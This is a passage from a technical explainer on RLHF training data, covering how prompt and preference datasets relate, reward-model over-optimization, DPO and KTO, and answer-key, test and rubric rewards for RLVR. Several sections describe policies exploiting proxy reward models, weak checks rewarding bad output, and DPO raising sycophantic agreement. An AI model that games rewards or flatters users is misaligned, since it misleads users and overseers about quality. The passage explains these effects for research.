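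Targeted prompts were also less useful with smaller reward models. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, the policy did worse on GSM8K when trained on either set of maths prompts than when trained on random UltraFeedback prompts. The maths prompts were closer to the test, but probably too different from the reward model's training data for it to score responses accurately.

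## Should both datasets use the same prompts?

The reward model should be trained on prompts similar to those used to train the policy, but the two datasets don't need identical prompts. Teaching material on RLHF often turns this into a rule that both datasets should come from the same distribution, so that a prompt from one could just as easily have appeared in the other. The rule is easy to follow for a single task, such as summarising posts from one website, but harder for a general assistant, because a team may have plenty of comparisons for some kinds of request and none for others.

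The rule doesn't specify whether the two datasets should contain the same individual prompts. It also doesn't cover responses, which keep changing during training even if the prompts stay the same.

### Reused prompts, shared pools and separate sources

The easiest option is to reuse the preference dataset's prompts and ignore its responses and labels. Ivison and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback, and ByteDance took Seed1.5-VL's RL prompts from its preference data. If the egg question appears in the preference dataset, the reward model has already learned from at least one comparison of answers to that question.

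A team can also draw different prompts for the two datasets from one pool. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with ready-made splits, collecting comparisons on one split and running PPO on another. A reward model might then learn from answers about boiled eggs and score answers about poached ones.

Splitting a finished preference dataset can have the same effect. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) randomly divided each of their preference datasets into two equal halves, one for the reward model and the other for PPO and DPO. Whether the halves share prompts depends on whether the code splits prompts or individual comparisons. Their own Chinese dataset has 261,874 comparisons but only 27,715 prompts, or about nine comparisons per prompt. If the code assigns comparisons at random, all nine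 end up in the same half only 0.4% of the time, so nearly every prompt appears in both halves. To keep the prompts separate, the code has to assign all of a prompt's comparisons to the same half.

Finally, the two datasets can take their prompts from different sources. This happens when a team uses a public reward model on its own prompts, or adds maths prompts to PPO without adding maths comparisons.

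### Seventeen PPO runs

RewardBench 2 provides the most direct test of the same-distribution rule. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu 3 preference mixture, which has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. Some of the reward models were trained on those pairs, some on a Skywork mixture of 80,000 pairs, and some on both.

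| Reward model started from | Preference pairs | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Tulu 3 8B model | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

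The policies trained with the first nine reward models all scored about 60, although the reward models' own benchmark scores varied widely. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs outscored seven of those nine on RewardBench 2 but produced weaker policies. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch in prompts.

That explanation fits the rule, but two runs are weak evidence for it, and the prompts weren't the only difference. The Tulu pairs include responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy that PPO then trained. They also have different labels from Skywork's pairs, and there are more than three times as many of them. Any of these differences could have helped.

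The gap is also small when the training settings match. Two reward models trained on the Tulu pairs for one epoch at the same learning rate produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. With the same settings, Skywork's pairs led to a score of 58.5, 1.0 to 1.8 points lower. The two Tulu runs differ by 0.8 points, so chance could explain much of the gap. Even with Skywork's pairs alone, the policy improved about three quarters as much as it did with the Tulu pairs.

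In a second test, without PPO, Malik and colleagues had the starting policy write 16 responses to each benchmark question, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. The Skywork reward model with matching settings reached 49.2, against 53.0 and 53.6 for the two Tulu ones. Because this test doesn't change the policy or use the PPO prompts, the gap suggests that the Skywork pairs were simply less useful for these tasks. But one of the first nine reward models did even worse at best-of-N, with 48.0, and still brought the policy to 60.2 in PPO. The Tulu pairs seem to help PPO in a way that best-of-N doesn't measure, and the shared prompts may be part of the reason.

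The matching runs used the same prompts for both stages, so they are better evidence for reusing prompts than for drawing new ones from the same source. None of the 17 runs tested new prompts drawn from the Tulu mixture's sources.

### Reward models with a different starting point

Changing the model that the reward model started from lowered the policy's score more. With the Tulu pairs and the same settings, the policy scored only 56.4 when the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 3.1 to 3.9 points lower than with the two built on Tulu 3 8B SFT. The other two Llama-based reward models were trained on both mixtures and led to even lower scores, 54.5 and 55.8. The training data for all three included the PPO prompts, so matching prompts did not prevent the drop.

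Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is closely related to the policy. Meta built it from Llama 3.1 8B, the same pretrained model that the Allen Institute for AI used to build the policy, but the two organizations trained their models differently afterwards. Malik and colleagues also reran the Llama-based reward models with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at best-of-N sampling, so they could rank the starting policy's responses well. Their problems may have begun when PPO changed those responses. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they started from, so a Llama-based one might push a Tulu policy towards an unfamiliar style. Malik and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

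### Old prompts, new responses

A reward model scores a prompt and a response together, so either one can differ from its training data. Suppose the preference dataset's prompts have distribution $p_R(x)$ and some group of models, $\mu$, wrote its responses. The policy practises on prompts with distribution $p_\pi(x)$ and writes its own responses. The reward model learns from the first of these combinations and scores the second:

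$$p_R(x)\,\mu(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad p_\pi(x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Using the same prompts makes $p_R$ and $p_\pi$ equal, which removes **prompt shift** but does not reduce **response shift**, the difference between $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$. That difference may be small at first, especially if the starting policy generated the responses in the preference dataset, but it grows during training as PPO changes the policy's responses.

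The egg question has only one preference pair, from which the reward model learned that an answer with a cooking time is better than one without. After some PPO training, every answer the policy writes might give a time, and the answers might differ only in whether they include a question about the size of the egg or end with a cheerful remark. The reward model still has to rank these answers, but because no pair for this prompt compared answers like them, it must rely on what it learned from other prompts, where cheerful answers may have won for some other reason.

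In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback's responses was about 7 percentage points less accurate at ranking the policy's own responses than one trained on the policy's responses.

### When higher scores mean worse answers

If training continues long enough, response shift can make the policy worse while its reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of it, made at OpenAI. The study needed far more judgments than people could provide, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth.

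The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learned from 90,000 of those pairs, and the policy then trained against a proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy and gold scores both rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

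$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the experiment. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For the invented values $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.09$, it would peak at 0.93, when the KL divergence is about 106. By a divergence of about 786, the whole improvement would be gone.

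Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, where both the true score and the noise are normally distributed and the noise has a quarter of the true score's variance. If a policy raises its proxy score by 1, its true score rises by 0.8 on average and the other 0.2 is noise, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall. A fall requires some other pattern of errors. It is plausible that the errors grow as responses become less like those in the preference dataset, so the policy moves towards text that the proxy scores far too highly.

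With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size barely beat chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Using four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results, but making four passes through the same comparisons was no better than making one.

The KL penalty made the policy drift less, but at any given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Stopping training early would have had much the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

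Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

### How much drift can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a team has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy drift by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average improvement $\Delta$ is limited by

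$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Because of the minimum, the smaller term sets the limit, either $K$ for drift or the logarithm for comparisons. If $K$ is smaller, letting the policy drift further could make better use of the comparisons. If the logarithm is smaller, further drift can't raise the limit and risks over-optimization.

The quantity $p$ is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues interpret it as a rough measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. With 100,000 comparisons, lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.01 reduces the logarithm from 12.2 to 7.6, which makes the useful amount of drift smaller and cuts the largest possible improvement by about a fifth. Using similar prompts in both datasets should work like raising $p$, but the proof doesn't cover that case because the model assumes that nobody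 picks the comparisons with the later prompts in mind.

Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons also soon bring less benefit. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.69 to the useful drift, whether the team starts with 10,000 or a million.

To test the formula, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and 600 responses to each. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. The predicted shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But the tests used best-of-N sampling and a direct reweighting of the policy's probabilities, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. A team with 100,000 comparisons therefore shouldn't treat a divergence of 12 as the point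 to stop PPO. The useful lesson is that a team with fewer or less relevant comparisons should let the policy drift less.

### Collecting comparisons again

Teams can also reduce response shift by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model. Anthropic's HH-RLHF team (Bai and colleagues) did this in 2022. Wolf and colleagues explain that the aim was to fix reward models that were unreliable at high scores because they had too little data there. Early policies rarely write excellent responses, so early comparisons seldom show which of two excellent responses is better. Meta also collected new comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, using its latest chat models as they improved.

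Wolf and colleagues tested repeated preference collection in a small simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters, most reward models had 70 million, and the gold model, which supplied the preference labels, had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a new reward model was trained on the labelled pairs. PPO then used AlpacaFarm instructions from another split.

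In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and eventually fell below the starting policy's score. The instructions for the comparisons and for PPO came from the same collection, so matching the two distributions did not prevent over-optimization. However, the KL penalty was very weak, with a weight 200 times smaller than InstructGPT's, so this policy could drift much further than most would.

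One version of the experiment nearly isolates the effect of new responses. It discarded the old comparisons each round, so the fourth reward model learned from 1,000 pairs, as the first had. PPO also restarted from the same SFT model each round. The main change was that a more advanced policy had written the responses in the pairs, and this was enough to prevent the collapse. This version was repeated four times rather than the usual eight.

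Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better still. The fourth reward model then trained on about four times as much data, which covered both early and late responses. Averaging the scores or weights of old and new reward models did not work as well with the smallest reward models, though the gap narrowed with larger ones.

Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was also the safest choice. When training continued from the latest policy instead, a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

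### Reuse the prompts or find new ones?

Reusing the preference dataset's prompts is a reasonable default for a first training run. The reward model's scores should be most reliable on prompts it was trained on, and reusing them avoids having to collect new ones. Malik and colleagues did nine runs with reused prompts, sound labels and a related reward model, and all nine worked well.

When prompts are reused, a reward model that has memorised its comparisons could reward answers for resembling the chosen response, even when a different answer would be better. There was little sign of this in Malik and colleagues' runs. Two of the reward models had gone through the Tulu pairs three times, and PPO on the same prompts still brought the policy to 59.6 and 60.2. However, the reported scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so later damage might not show up in them.

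A split like TaP's avoids the problem if it separates the prompts, but PPO then doesn't use the labels in its half of the data. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, halving a dataset of TaP's size lowers the largest possible improvement by only about 3%. In practice the loss may be larger, since Malik and colleagues found that training on only part of either preference mixture made their reward models worse. Jin and colleagues still used the labels in the PPO half because they also ran DPO on it, and DPO needs the pairs. A team that uses only PPO can keep all its comparisons for the reward model and collect separate, unlabelled prompts for PPO.

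The better argument for new prompts is that they can cover more of the requests the finished model will receive. People may have compared answers to 10,000 prompts, but the model will receive millions of requests, many of them unlike any prompt in the preference dataset. Whether training the policy on these other kinds of prompts helps depends on the reward model, as Ivison and colleagues found with their maths prompts.

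Before a long training run, a team can test the reward model on new prompts by having the current policy write two responses to each of 400 prompts, asking people to choose between them, and measuring how often the reward model matches their choices. With an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way. The team should compare the result with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses to familiar prompts. Comparing it with accuracy on the original pairs would mix the effect of new prompts with the effect of new responses. If the reward model does much worse on the new prompts, the team can leave them out of PPO for now and use them to collect the next round of comparisons.

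## What if preference pairs train the policy directly?

In the classic pipeline, preference pairs affect the policy only through the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs. The preference dataset then supplies both the prompts and the judgements, so the basic method doesn't need a separate prompt dataset. Many teams have since reintroduced one, because a policy trained only on a fixed set of pairs gets no feedback on its own new responses.

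### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the usual objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For one prompt $x$, some algebra turns that objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

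$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. It doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, its probability rises by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the other's.

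Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. PPO moves towards it through rollouts. *Direct Preference Optimization* instead solves the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's, so this term cancels, like any other offset $C(x)$. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for one pair is

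$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward that replaces a reward model's score. This form doesn't restrict which preferences the policy can learn. Under mild conditions, any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model differs from one of this form by a term that depends only on the prompt.

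### The egg pair under DPO

Suppose that, partway through training, the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the six-minute answer, and 0.37 times as likely to produce the "until it is ready" answer. The logarithms of these ratios are +2 and −1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the difference between the implicit rewards is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, so the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.55$.

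| State of the policy | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Sigmoid | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| Chosen more probable, rejected less | +2 | −1 | 0.574 | 0.55 |
| Both less probable | −1 | −4 | 0.574 | 0.55 |

As in reward model training, the update pushes the two responses apart. The gradient on each log-probability has magnitude $\beta(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.043 in the second row. A version of the loss without the $1-\sigma$ weighting could make the model degenerate.

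The third row has the same loss as the second, although both responses have become less probable than they were at the start. The lost probability has gone to other responses, and the pair contains no information about their quality. In PPO, the policy would start to generate those responses and the reward model would score them, whereas DPO with a fixed dataset has no step that scores them.

### A file with everything in it

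The loss is computed from the preference file and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to its text, so the policy doesn't write any responses during training. For its Tulu 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI computed the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole file in advance, so it didn't need to keep that model in memory (*Tulu 3*, 2024). PPO can't compute them in advance because the policy writes the responses during training.

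DPO trains the policy directly on $D_R$ and doesn't use $D_\pi$. A team that wants better cooking advice can't just add 5,000 cooking prompts, because each prompt also needs two responses and a judgement of which is better.

The source of the responses also matters more than one would expect from the loss. In the original recipe, the reference model writes both responses to each prompt, and people then compare them. For teams that reuse public pairs from a model they don't have, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, to make it more like the model that wrote them. Researchers call responses on-policy if the current version of the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if they came from an earlier version or another model.

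### Generating pairs from prompts

A team can make new pairs by giving a prompt dataset to the current policy:

```python
for prompts in batches(prompt_dataset):
    first = policy.generate(prompts)
    second = policy.generate(prompts)
    chosen, rejected = judge(prompts, first, second)
    policy.dpo_update(prompts, chosen, rejected)
```

The judge can be a reward model, a language model or a person. Online DPO runs this loop for every batch, so the pairs always come from a very recent policy. Iterative DPO generates a large set of pairs, trains on all of them, and repeats the cycle a few times with the updated policy. Offline DPO uses one fixed dataset throughout.

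New pairs reduce response shift because the current policy writes both responses. However, online DPO needs a prompt dataset, rollouts and a judge, which are most of what DPO removed. If the judge is a reward model, the team also needs preference data to train it, so it uses both of the original datasets again. Online DPO still avoids PPO's value model. Ivison and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues found that offline DPO did poorly when the pairs were unlike the starting model's own output, and that a partly online version did better on safety and coding tests.

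### Tulu 3's partly on-policy pairs

The Tulu 3 team generated its pairs once, before DPO began. It followed UltraFeedback's method, with an updated pool of models and GPT-4o as the judge. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. For some prompts, the Tulu 3 SFT model, which DPO would then train, wrote one of the responses.

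The team tested whether on-policy responses help by comparing three sets of pairs on the same prompts: pairs written entirely by other models, pairs in which one response always came from the SFT model, and a mixture of both kinds. Including the SFT model's responses improved the average result. But the set the team labelled "on-policy" contributed only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs (about 7%) in the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model. The mix for the 70-billion-parameter model had 334,302 pairs.

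Adding new prompts improved performance more than adding new pairs for existing prompts. Combining UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt in more ways raised the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 without adding any prompts, but the average score barely changed and scores on some benchmarks fell slightly. Performance rose with the number of different prompts. Prompts that the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, although the best mix included both.

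The team also turned preference datasets back into prompt datasets. It took the prompts from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, discarded the responses and labels, and made new preference pairs with its own pipeline. DPO on the new pairs gave better results than DPO on the originals. This shows that old prompts can still be useful after their responses are dated. Both the responses and the judge changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

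### Olmo 3 and the value of a bad response

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI relied heavily on off-policy pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, so no judge had to compare them. This method, called delta learning, depends more on the difference in quality between the two responses than on how good either one is.

Olmo 3 Think, the version trained to reason at length before answering, shows why the rejected response matters. Fine-tuning the model further on Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, but it improved when Ettinger and colleagues paired the same kind of responses with weaker ones and used DPO. The DPO dataset contained pairs for 200,000 prompts.

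Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, used 259,922 prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the two main parts as 125,000 delta-learning pairs and 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 picked from the responses of 23 open models. Another 10,000 prompts extended the data to conversations with several turns. Before settling on this mix, the team compared several sources of pairs on a 7-billion-parameter development model:

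| Pairs used for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 51.9 |
| The previous generation's preference data | 55.5 |
| New responses from better models, with GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 |
| Same, but always including weak models | 56.3 |
| Same, and always rejecting the worst response | 57.4 |
| Delta learning only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning plus GPT-judged pairs | 60.4 |

Better models and a better judge didn't help at first, probably because most responses were good, so the pairs had little contrast. Making the rejected responses worse added 2.0 points. These results support high-contrast pairs, but they don't show whether pairs with some of Olmo's own responses would have worked even better.

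Preference pairs from a single strong model and a single weak one may not provide enough variety. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested five such combinations on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. They raised its average score by a mean of 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for an existing mixed preference dataset. The combination used for Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, added only 0.17. It had added 5.7 points to Olmo's development model, which was larger and had only been through SFT, so the benefit may depend heavily on the starting model. Olmo 3's best mix also combined delta learning with a more varied source.

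DPO can also teach the model unintended differences between chosen and rejected responses. Strong models tend to write longer responses, and in a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered delta-learning pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer. To keep the model from learning to ramble, the team limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. Sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong, is harder to filter out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that its rate more than doubled after Olmo 3's DPO stage and stayed high through the later reinforcement learning. Training on delta-learning pairs alone produced more of it than training on GPT-judged pairs alone, probably because the chosen responses in the delta-learning pairs all came from one model, so DPO kept rewarding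 that model's tendencies.

### PPO and DPO on the same labels

Ivison and colleagues made the best-known matched comparison of PPO and DPO in 2024. They used the starting model and 11 benchmarks from their comparison of datasets. For each of five datasets, they trained one copy of the model with DPO and another with PPO, whose reward model and prompts came from the same dataset. The methods therefore had equal amounts of labelled data, although PPO also learned from the responses it generated. These are the average scores:

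| Preference dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO was ahead on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Its largest average lead was 2.9 points in coding, where it was ahead on all five datasets. It also led by 1.3 points in reasoning. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to work through a problem step by step unprompted, which may explain some of that lead.

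Two of the other averages depend heavily on a single dataset. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 against DPO's 67.3. Without that dataset, DPO was slightly ahead. PPO was 2.5 points behind in truthfulness, mostly because it scored 8 points lower on Nectar. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset for both methods, PPO was 2.2 points ahead in truthfulness.

PPO can also use resources that offline DPO can't, such as a larger reward model. With UltraFeedback, a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO's average from 62.2 to 62.8. On a newer 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO scored 64.9 with a small reward model and 65.8 with the large one. (Ivison and colleagues write that DPO did better on Llama 3, but their own results show the opposite.)

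*Tulu 3*, a later paper from the same institute, found no such lead. Its test started with an early SFT model that averaged 55.7. Standard DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the score to 55.2, and two PPO runs lowered it to 54.5 and 55.5. A version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens, so that long responses don't dominate, scored between 46.8 and 57.3 depending on the settings. That 10.5-point range is 15 times the 0.7-point gap between PPO and DPO in the 2024 comparison, so a careful search for settings could easily matter more than the choice of method.

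Later in development, the team compared PPO with length-normalized DPO on a newer preference mix, using the same prompts for both. PPO scored slightly lower, but the team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, so tuning might have closed the gap. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, about 14 times as much machine time as DPO, which took about 4 hours on one. The team chose DPO for its preference data and kept PPO for tasks where a program could check the answer.

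Olmo 3 also uses both DPO and reinforcement learning. On a subset of benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.1 after SFT. DPO alone raised the average to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. The scores come from one run each, and the reinforcement learning used other rewards and prompts, so this isn't another matched comparison. Still, the results suggest that a team needn't choose between the two methods.

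### Which prompts are worth labelling?

DPO needs a judgement for every prompt, so useless prompts cost more than they do in PPO. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a way to find the useful ones before anyone labels them. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and an existing reward model gives the probability that each would beat each of the others. The preference variance is the variance of those probabilities:

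$$\mathrm{PVar}[x] = \mathrm{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)\Big]$$

The average probability is always 0.5, because every pair counts in both orders. The variance is zero if all the responses have equal scores, and it approaches its maximum of 0.25 if the reward model gives every pair a probability close to 0 or 1. The four egg answers with scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a preference variance of 0.019. If the score gaps were ten times larger, it would be 0.20.

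Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. This parallels Razin and colleagues' cube-root result for reward variance in reinforcement learning. Because the proof gives only an upper limit, a high variance doesn't guarantee a large update or a useful one.

In the first experiments, the reward model also chose the best and worst generated responses to form each pair. Training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on a random half in all four combinations of model and dataset. The gain was 0.2 to 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as judge, after correction for response length. Choosing prompts by the largest reward gap between any two responses worked less well in separate tests.

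The most striking result used UltraFeedback's original pairs. Guo and colleagues call these labels human, but they came from GPT-4. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did better after training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance than after training on the full set:

| Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
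| Top 10% of prompts | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Full set, best checkpoint | 32.5 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Full set, final checkpoint | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

Selection may not explain all of this, because the small run was also much shorter. It processed about 12,000 pairs over two epochs, while the full run's first evaluation came after 64,000. Too much DPO can hurt performance. In Olmo 3's experiments, scores on two benchmarks stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and further training sometimes lowered them. A run on a random 10% of UltraFeedback would show how much of the gain came from prompt selection.

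The method could still save a lot of labelling. A team could use a reward model and five responses per prompt to rank a large prompt dataset, then pay people to compare responses only for the prompts near the top. Reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters all worked for this ranking in Guo and colleagues' tests.

### Training on single responses

Many products collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on one response, which doesn't give DPO anything to compare it with. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, can use this feedback directly:

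```json
{"prompt": "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?",
 "completion": "Boil it until it is ready, then serve.",
 "label": false}
```

KTO uses the same implicit reward as DPO but compares it with a baseline rather than with the reward of a second response. The baseline is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model on average. Training pushes the rewards of good responses above the baseline and those of bad responses below it. Separate weights for good and bad responses can compensate when one label is much more common. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired the loss function.

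Single labels are easier to collect than comparisons, but they mix the quality of the response with the difficulty of the prompt. A user may give a thumbs down because nobody could have answered the question well. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so they share its difficulty. A team can turn each pair into two KTO records by labelling the chosen response good and the rejected one bad, but some labels will be wrong because a chosen response can still be bad.

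## What if a checker, a rubric or a judging model gives the reward?

When a reward model scores the responses, a prompt record needs only the prompt, because the reward model's weights already contain what it has learned about good answers. Many newer pipelines instead put some of that information in the record, as a correct answer, a set of tests, a list of criteria or a sample response. A grader uses this information to score the policy's response, but the policy still receives only the prompt.

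### Answer keys and tests

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response. The simplest record has a question and its answer:

```json
{"prompt": "A café boils eggs 12 at a time. How many batches does it need for 100 eggs?",
 "answer": "9"}
```

This record has the same form as an SFT record, but the training code uses the "9" differently. SFT would train the model to write "9" straight after the question. In RLVR, the policy writes its own working and a final answer, and the checker compares that answer with the "9". The reward is usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the update changes the probability of the words the policy wrote. Two responses can reach 9 by different routes and both earn the full reward, even if one of them has faulty working.

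The policy could also score well by remembering answers from an earlier training stage. Wang and colleagues prevented this in Nemotron-Cascade by using different prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning.

Even with an answer key, the checker may be a language model, because a correct answer can be worded differently from the key, such as "nine batches" instead of "9". NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to check maths and science answers when it trained part of Nemotron 3.5 Super (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

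For code, the record has tests instead of an answer:

```json
{"prompt": "Write a Python function batches(eggs, size) that returns the number of batches needed.",
 "tests": ["batches(100, 12) == 9", "batches(96, 12) == 8"]}
```

The second test catches a program that divides, rounds down and always adds 1. That program gives the right result for 100 eggs but wrongly returns nine batches for 96. With only the first test, the policy would get full reward for that program.

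Teams can also make ordinary chat prompts checkable by adding a constraint, such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues made some of their 60,000 custom instruction-following records this way, using prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. But the checker tests only the constraint, so a terrible summary gets the full reward for "write a summary within 300 words" if it is short enough. In early experiments, training with this kind of checker alone undid some of the improvement in general response quality from RLHF.

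### Rubrics

Most requests have no single correct answer, but a team can often list what a good answer should do. A rubric record for the original egg question might look like this:

```json
{"prompt": "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?",
 "rubric": [
   {"criterion": "Gives a time between five and seven minutes", "weight": 3},
   {"criterion": "Makes no false claims", "weight": 2},
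   {"criterion": "Explains how to stop the egg cooking", "weight": 1}]}
```

A language model usually decides whether the response meets each criterion. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which uses rubrics to train a model that marks essays, gives the usual formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

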